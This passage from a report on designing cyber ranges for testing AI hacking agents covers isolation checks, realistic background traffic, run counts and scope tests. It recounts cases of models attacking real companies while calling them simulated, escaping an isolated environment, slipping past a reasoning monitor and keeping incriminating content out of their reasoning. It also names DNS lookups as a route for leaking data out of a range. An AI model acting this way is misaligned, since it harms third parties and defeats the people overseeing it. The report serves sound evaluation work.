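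A realistic range might still lack the services an agent needs to go out of scope. In the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 spent several hundred of its 1,881 actions looking for an email account and a phone number before it could publish the package. In a range where no mail provider accepted new customers, the attempt would have ended at that search. The tester would have recorded that the agent published nothing, even though only the lack of a sign-up page stopped it.

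To observe a supply-chain attack from beginning to end, the builder needs public mail, a code-sharing site, a registry that accepts uploads, and reviewers who answer. An update repository that only the organisers can fill is not enough. Language models could play the reviewers, but the tester should check how often these models reject harmful code from an ordinary human attacker.

### Checking that the range is closed

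Both companies in the Anthropic case thought their test environment was closed. A range's name or description can't prove that it is closed, and even a correct design may not guarantee it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability before they broke into Hugging Face. In Zero Energy, the router error gave the agents more access inside the range than AISI intended, even though internet access was off. AISI also didn't know about a misconfiguration in its own research platform until its AI agents found it.

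JYVSECTEC built RGCE for use with real malware, so it has had good reason to keep the range closed. But most malware follows a plan its author wrote in advance, whereas an AI agent can spend fifteen hours looking for a way out and change its approach after every failure. An evaluator should therefore ask to see the isolation tested before the first run.

The obvious check is to try to open a well-known website from inside the range. It works poorly in RGCE, because the range uses real public addresses for its modelled organisations. A reply from a bank's address could come from the copy or from the bank. A better check uses a server that cannot exist inside the range:

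1. The tester sets up a server on the real internet, with a new name and an address that the range does not use.
2. From every kind of machine that the agent might control, staff try to reach the server through the web, mail, name lookups and direct connections.
3. The tester reads the outside server's log, while staff examine a recording of traffic on the range's outermost links. Neither should contain anything from the range.
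4. Staff repeat the check after any change to the network, and include the physical computers that run the virtual machines.

Even if a laptop in the range cannot open any outside connection, its name server might still pass domain name lookups to the real internet, and an agent could hide data in them. The tester should therefore also run the name server for the new domain name and check it for lookups from the range.

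Some openings are deliberate, such as a controlled link to a model outside the range. Staff should test the link by trying to send something it is supposed to block. These checks can find only the routes that somebody thinks to try, so the range also needs an alarm for unexpected outgoing traffic and a person who can cut the connection.

The alarm should depend on the agent's actions, not its explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A recording of packets leaving the range would have shown the problem regardless of the model's reasoning.

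### Whether agents behave differently in a simulation

The most serious objection to using a closed range to test whether an agent stays in scope is that the agent may know it is in one. AISI names this as the main limitation of its September results. An agent that recognizes the range might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic's later investigation provides the most detailed evidence. In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now thinks that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards this conclusion, and that Anthropic relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. When researchers showed individual pieces of output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the run itself, the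 model clearly recognised such evidence following only 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, editing the transcript to make the surroundings look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the edits. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of replays.

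Suspicion alone had little effect on what this model did, whereas certainty had a large one. This is mildly encouraging for range builders, since a few imperfections may not ruin a test. But the replays started from a transcript in which the model was already heading towards the attack, which may have made it more likely to continue.

In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The problem is harder to judge in the newer models because they took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on a real network, or they might have called that a simulation too, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside the simulation.

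A tester also can't rely on the agent's written reasoning to reveal whether it has noticed the simulation, because the agent may recognise it without mentioning it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Cues that a closed internet removes and adds

An agent can quickly recognise a small test network because web addresses don't work, every machine has a private IP address, and the target is the only organisation. RGCE removes these cues with public IP addresses and shared services. An agent can look up the payment provider, find it at a plausible IP address in another country and open its website.

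An agent that looks closely at a copy of a third-party system may find signs that it is fake. A real payment provider has years of news coverage, job adverts and customer complaints, while the copy may have three pages and no history. Content also goes stale. If the builder filled the news sites in March and the test runs in November, the agent will find no news from the past eight months. The builder can set the range's clocks back to March, since a closed network has its own time source, but must then check that certificates and login records fit the earlier date.

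Some cues come from outside the background. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. A convincing copy of the internet would not help if the agent's own machine contained such traces, and removing them is probably the easiest improvement a tester can make.

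No builder can remove every sign that an environment is simulated, because a model may mistake real features for such signs. Mythos 5 treated genuine certificate authorities as fake because it did not recognise them, and took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. A model's training text ends before the model is put to use, so real details from the present can look invented.

### When the agent takes a real system for a simulated one

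An agent that mistakes a real company for part of the simulation can damage that company. This is more dangerous than the problem testers usually worry about, which is that an agent may recognise a simulation and spoil the result. In AISI's July runs, one agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but apparently still concluded that the developers there were part of the scenario, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. More realistic ranges may add to this risk. Anthropic points out that cyber ranges commonly contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not clearly show a model that it has left the exercise.

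A tester can reduce the danger by basing the rule on permission. The furniture company's brief could list the systems that the agent may attack and rule out everything else, whether or not it looks simulated. The tester can then score a break-in at the payment provider as a violation without deciding what the agent believed. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. When researchers changed the Opus 4.7 transcript to include clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

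However, an agent may become less likely to follow its instructions during a long run. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope into the Mythos 5 transcript near the harmful actions. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A brief at the start of a fifteen-hour run may therefore have little effect by the time the agent finds the payment provider. The tester can repeat the rule during the run, but should report how often, because the same agent may get no reminders when somebody else uses it.

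## Designing a test that measures the effect of background

To measure the effect of background, a tester has to run the same agent on the same attack path with and without the background, changing nothing else. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, treats evaluations as experiments and borrows methods from other sciences to plan and analyse them. The method is not difficult, but it takes more runs than most published tests of intrusion agents have used.

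### Choosing what to compare

The tester should start by writing down the decision that depends on the result. Kampourakis and colleagues point out that NIST and ECSO advise buyers to define their own requirements before using a checklist. Suppose an AI developer tests its models on a quiet range and is thinking of renting a populated one. It might decide that a change of 30 percentage points in the success rate would justify the rent and that a change of 5 would not. The size of change it cares about will determine how many runs it needs.

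The attack path has to be the same on both networks. The tester can write it down as an attack tree, which Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses to record what each step depends on. At the furniture company, for example, the agent can log in to the database only after it has the password. Before the test, staff should run a fixed script through all six steps on both networks. If the script fails on the busy network, adding the background probably broke the path.

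The path also has to suit the agent's ability. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, so a change to the network could not have raised Astra's success rate or lowered Sol's. A few pilot runs on the quiet network will show whether the agent succeeds about half the time, which leaves room for its success rate to rise or fall.

Next, the tester chooses which kind of background to vary. If the busy network has shoppers, an office full of documents and a payment provider, and the agent does worse there, the tester won't know which of them made the difference. That may not matter to a developer who is only deciding whether to rent the whole range, but a builder who wants to know what to add should vary one kind at a time.

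The added material should also fit together. Ghanem's (2025) talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* gives the example of a suspicious PDF in one part of a network that reveals how other parts are built. Such connections are hard to produce with tools that assemble ranges automatically from standard pieces. An agent may quickly learn to ignore documents that never refer to anything else on the network.

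### Keeping everything else the same

Every run has to use the same version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development) completed it in 6 of 10. If a tester had used the older checkpoint on a quiet network and the newer one on a busy network, the improvement between checkpoints could have hidden a drop in performance caused by the background.

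The agent's tools, instructions and starting information should also stay the same, including any login, address or warning about decoys. A single token limit needs to cover all copies of the agent. In some configurations that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, the main agent could start as many helpers as it wanted. Such an agent might start more helpers on a busy network, which would give it a larger budget there if each helper had its own limit. The researchers also saw agents retrieve published solutions to exercises, so the attack path should be one that nobody has described online.

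The order of the runs should be random, in case the model's servers slow down or a machine develops a fault halfway through the test. Before each run, Nyberg and colleagues chose the conditions at random, restored the network from a saved state, and waited half an hour for the machines to settle.

Background that repeats exactly is unrealistic, and *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) calls for simulated users whose actions vary unpredictably. The tester can control this variation by giving each busy run its own seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices. Anyone investigating a strange result can then reuse the seed to repeat the same schedule of emails and logins.

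Before the first run, the tester should write down what counts as success, which score matters most and how to treat interrupted runs. An infrastructure problem ended one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its score is 11 of 11 or 11 of 12, depending on whether that run counts. The difference is small there, but suppose the busy network crashes in 8 runs of 40 and the quiet one never does. Excluding those 8 runs could hide a real effect, especially if the agent's own scanning caused the crashes. A reasonable rule is to repeat a run if the fault lies outside the modelled network and count it if the fault lies inside.

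The agent must not be able to access the record used for scoring. In the Swedish experiment, the attacker's log was stored in the range's administration layer, and neither the attacker nor the defender could enter the monitoring network.

### Two networks, with and without a defender

If the tester also switches an active defender on and off, the test has four conditions. The table gives hypothetical success rates for a case where background matters only when a defender is present.

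| | Quiet network | Busy network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Active defender | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |

The background makes no difference to the agent's success rate without a defender but raises it by 30 points when one is present, perhaps because the defender spends time on false alarms. A tester who ran only the two undefended conditions would wrongly conclude that background never affects this agent's success rate.

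The columns show that the defender cuts the agent's success rate by 50 percentage points on the quiet network but only 20 on the busy one. A company deciding how far to rely on its security team should use the busy-network result, since its own network is busy too.

Averaging the two rows can be misleading. The average success rate is 35 per cent on the quiet network and 50 per cent on the busy one, but these figures describe neither a defended company nor an undefended one. If background lowered the rate by 20 points without a defender and raised it by 20 points with one, the average effect would be zero.

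Nyberg's team found a pattern like the one in the table, but its strength depended on the attacker. Adding simulated staff raised the automated defenders' total penalty by 80 to 109 per cent when the attacker took the fastest route, but by only 5 to 14 per cent when it explored more widely. The researchers think the exploring attacker's scans set off alerts much like those the staff caused, so the defenders were already overreacting before the staff were added. A result from a quiet, methodical agent may therefore not apply to one that scans everything.

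The defender has to be equally skilled in every run. A human analyst would learn from the earlier runs and by the third would go straight to the upload form. An automated defender can start afresh each time, so it suits the repeated runs. The tester can add a few runs with analysts who haven't seen the attack. RAND warns that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

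### How many runs

Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs on the quiet network and 3 of 10 on the busy one, with no defender on either. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the background has no effect. Nine successes can be spread over 20 runs in 167,960 ways, and 62,120 of them put six or more on one network. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,120 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

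This result leaves open whether the background hinders the agent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on the success rate runs from a gain of about 12 percentage points to a loss of about 60. Even if the true success rates were 60 per cent without the background and 30 per cent with it, a test with ten runs on each network would produce a significant result only about one time in eight.

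The tester can calculate a better number in advance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 30 per cent, the usual formula gives the number of runs needed on each network:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. Fisher's test is stricter than the one the formula is based on, so a tester using it needs nearly 50 runs on each network. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs, about 97 on each network for a fall from 60 to 40 per cent.

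The test has 168 runs, 42 in each of the four conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, the test would cost about $28,000, and ten copies of the range could finish it in 11 days, plus time for resets. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solve. At that rate, the test would cost about $72,000 and take 30 days on ten copies, plus time for resets. Tokens for an AI defender would add to the cost.

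Showing that background matters more with a defender than without one takes still more runs, because the tester has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. For the hypothetical rates in the table, it takes about 71 runs per condition. A significant effect with a defender and a non-significant effect without one don't show that the effects differ, because they could be nearly the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

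Testers may still need repeated runs when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, is set to zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their configurations of AI agents that fix software ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the scores varied even at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the small differences grew into different approaches to the task. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task and a calculation like the one above to choose the number.

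Forty-two runs per condition on one attack path measure the effect of background fairly precisely for that path, but the effect may differ at another company. The tester could instead model six companies and run each seven times with background and seven times without, which also makes 42 runs per condition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions. The tester can likewise compare each company with its own quiet version, so that differences in difficulty between companies don't obscure the effect of the background.

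### When to count steps

Counting the steps an agent completes gives more information than recording only whether it passed or failed. Ghanem recommends predetermined checkpoints for this reason, along with automatic graders that read the logs and summarise where agents get stuck.

Suppose the agent completes an average of 5 of the 6 steps on the quiet network and 4 on the busy one, with a standard deviation of 1.4 steps on each. The tester then needs about 31 runs per network for the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Scoring each run only as pass or fail might require 42.

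But a step count can make a serious effect look small. If every quiet run completes all six steps and every busy run stops after five, the average falls by only a sixth, even though the agent never gets the customer records in the busy runs. A step count can also understate the progress of an agent that takes an unplanned route. If the agent finds the database password in an employee's mailbox, it will get credit for only the last two steps on a rigid checklist.

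The attack tree should include alternative routes, and the report should always state how often the agent reached the goal. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for scoring a whole operation. If steps carry different weights, the tester can vary the weights and see whether the conclusion changes, a check that Kampourakis and colleagues recommend for comparing ranges.

A graph of steps completed against tokens used is often more informative than the final step count, because it shows whether background stops the agent or only delays it. The graph should also show how many runs each part of the line is based on. In AISI's graph for The Last Ones, some models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so their lines are less certain beyond 10 million tokens.

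### How the test can go wrong

Most faults in such a test leave traces in the logs. The table lists those to look for before anyone interprets the scores.

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The background adds a shortcut | The agent reaches the goal on the busy network without using the planned path | Remove the shortcut and repeat all the busy runs, or report it as part of the background |
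| An artefact marks the target | The agent picks the real database out of twenty similar servers far more often than chance, before it has read anything that points there | Build the targets and the extra hosts from the same templates, with similar names, dates and activity |
| Traffic slows the tools | Commands time out more often, and even the fixed script takes longer | Add processors or network capacity, or limit the agent by actions as well as hours |
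| Runs are not independent | Success rises with the order of the runs, or the agent uses a password it hasn't found in the current run | Check the resets, including accounts and messages outside the target company |
| The budget runs out | Many busy runs end at the limit while the agent is still completing steps | Repeat some runs on both networks with twice the budget |
| The background stops | Traffic and logins drop partway through a run | Monitor the simulated users, and apply the rule for interrupted runs |

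The fixed script helps separate these faults. It does not read documents or choose between servers, so background doesn't change the steps it takes. If the script takes 10 minutes on the quiet network and 25 on the busy one, the delay comes from the network or the machines. If it takes 10 minutes on both but the agent takes far longer on the busy one, the agent is probably spending the extra time on the background material.

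Shortcuts, such as leftover passwords, are harder to deal with because real companies have them too. If testers remove every leftover password, they rule out the main way background could help the agent and can find out only whether it hinders. A better approach is to decide beforehand how many working passwords to leave, for example one per 500 hosts, and remove the rest. Testers can then report the successes that used one of those passwords separately from those that followed the original path.

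Running out of tokens can also be a legitimate result. If an attacker could afford only 100 million tokens, an agent that needs 150 million on a busy network has failed for a realistic reason. But the tester should report that the agent ran out of tokens, since next year's attacker may be able to afford more. AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens for a different reason, which is to make models comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do.

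### How much background to pay for

A tester should pay for the background that could change the decision, which depends on the purpose of the test.

Measuring **an upper bound on capability** requires the least background. The range needs only the attack path and whatever the agent's tools require, and any remaining money is better spent on tokens and repeated attempts. In *Pandora*, Jiang, Choi and Ko (2020) left traffic and user behaviour out of a range for automated attack tools because they tested only whether a tool could exploit a vulnerable program. Their range ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

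Repeated attempts also make background matter less for this purpose. If the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the quiet network and 30 per cent on the busy one, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 99 per cent and 83 per cent respectively. But a quiet range doesn't give a true upper bound if real networks contain leftover passwords the agent could use, so the tester should add a few runs that include such passwords.

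**A forecast of real-world success** needs the most realism, including organisation environments with old files and systems, ordinary users and defenders who can respond. Background is only part of this, because even thousands of simulated emails would not make up for a missing protection that would block the attack at a real company. Zero Energy had no cloud identity services, although AISI notes that most organisations use them. AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protection, including a feature that guards stored passwords, because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

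A forecast also requires testing on a variety of networks. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. To estimate that share, a tester would learn more from ten different company networks of 50 hosts each than from one network of 500.

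A test of detection needs a defender and ordinary activity in the records the defender reads. An office network therefore needs simulated employees and an administrator. A copy of the public internet adds little unless the attack crosses it. The builder can add activity until the number of false alarms per hour is close to that of a similar real company.

A model's success at breaking into networks is a poor guide to how well it avoids detection, so a test should score detection separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 100 per cent on tasks that simulate attacks on networks, but only 52 per cent on tasks about evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 and 51 per cent, so Astra was better at attacking networks but almost the same at evasion.

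**A test of staying in scope** needs third-party systems that the agent can find and attack, with enough working services for it to complete an attack. Heavy traffic and hundreds of office laptops are mostly unnecessary. The money should be spent on more runs, because even a rare violation can do serious harm. If an agent never leaves its scope in 42 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The tester would need about 300 runs without a violation to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.
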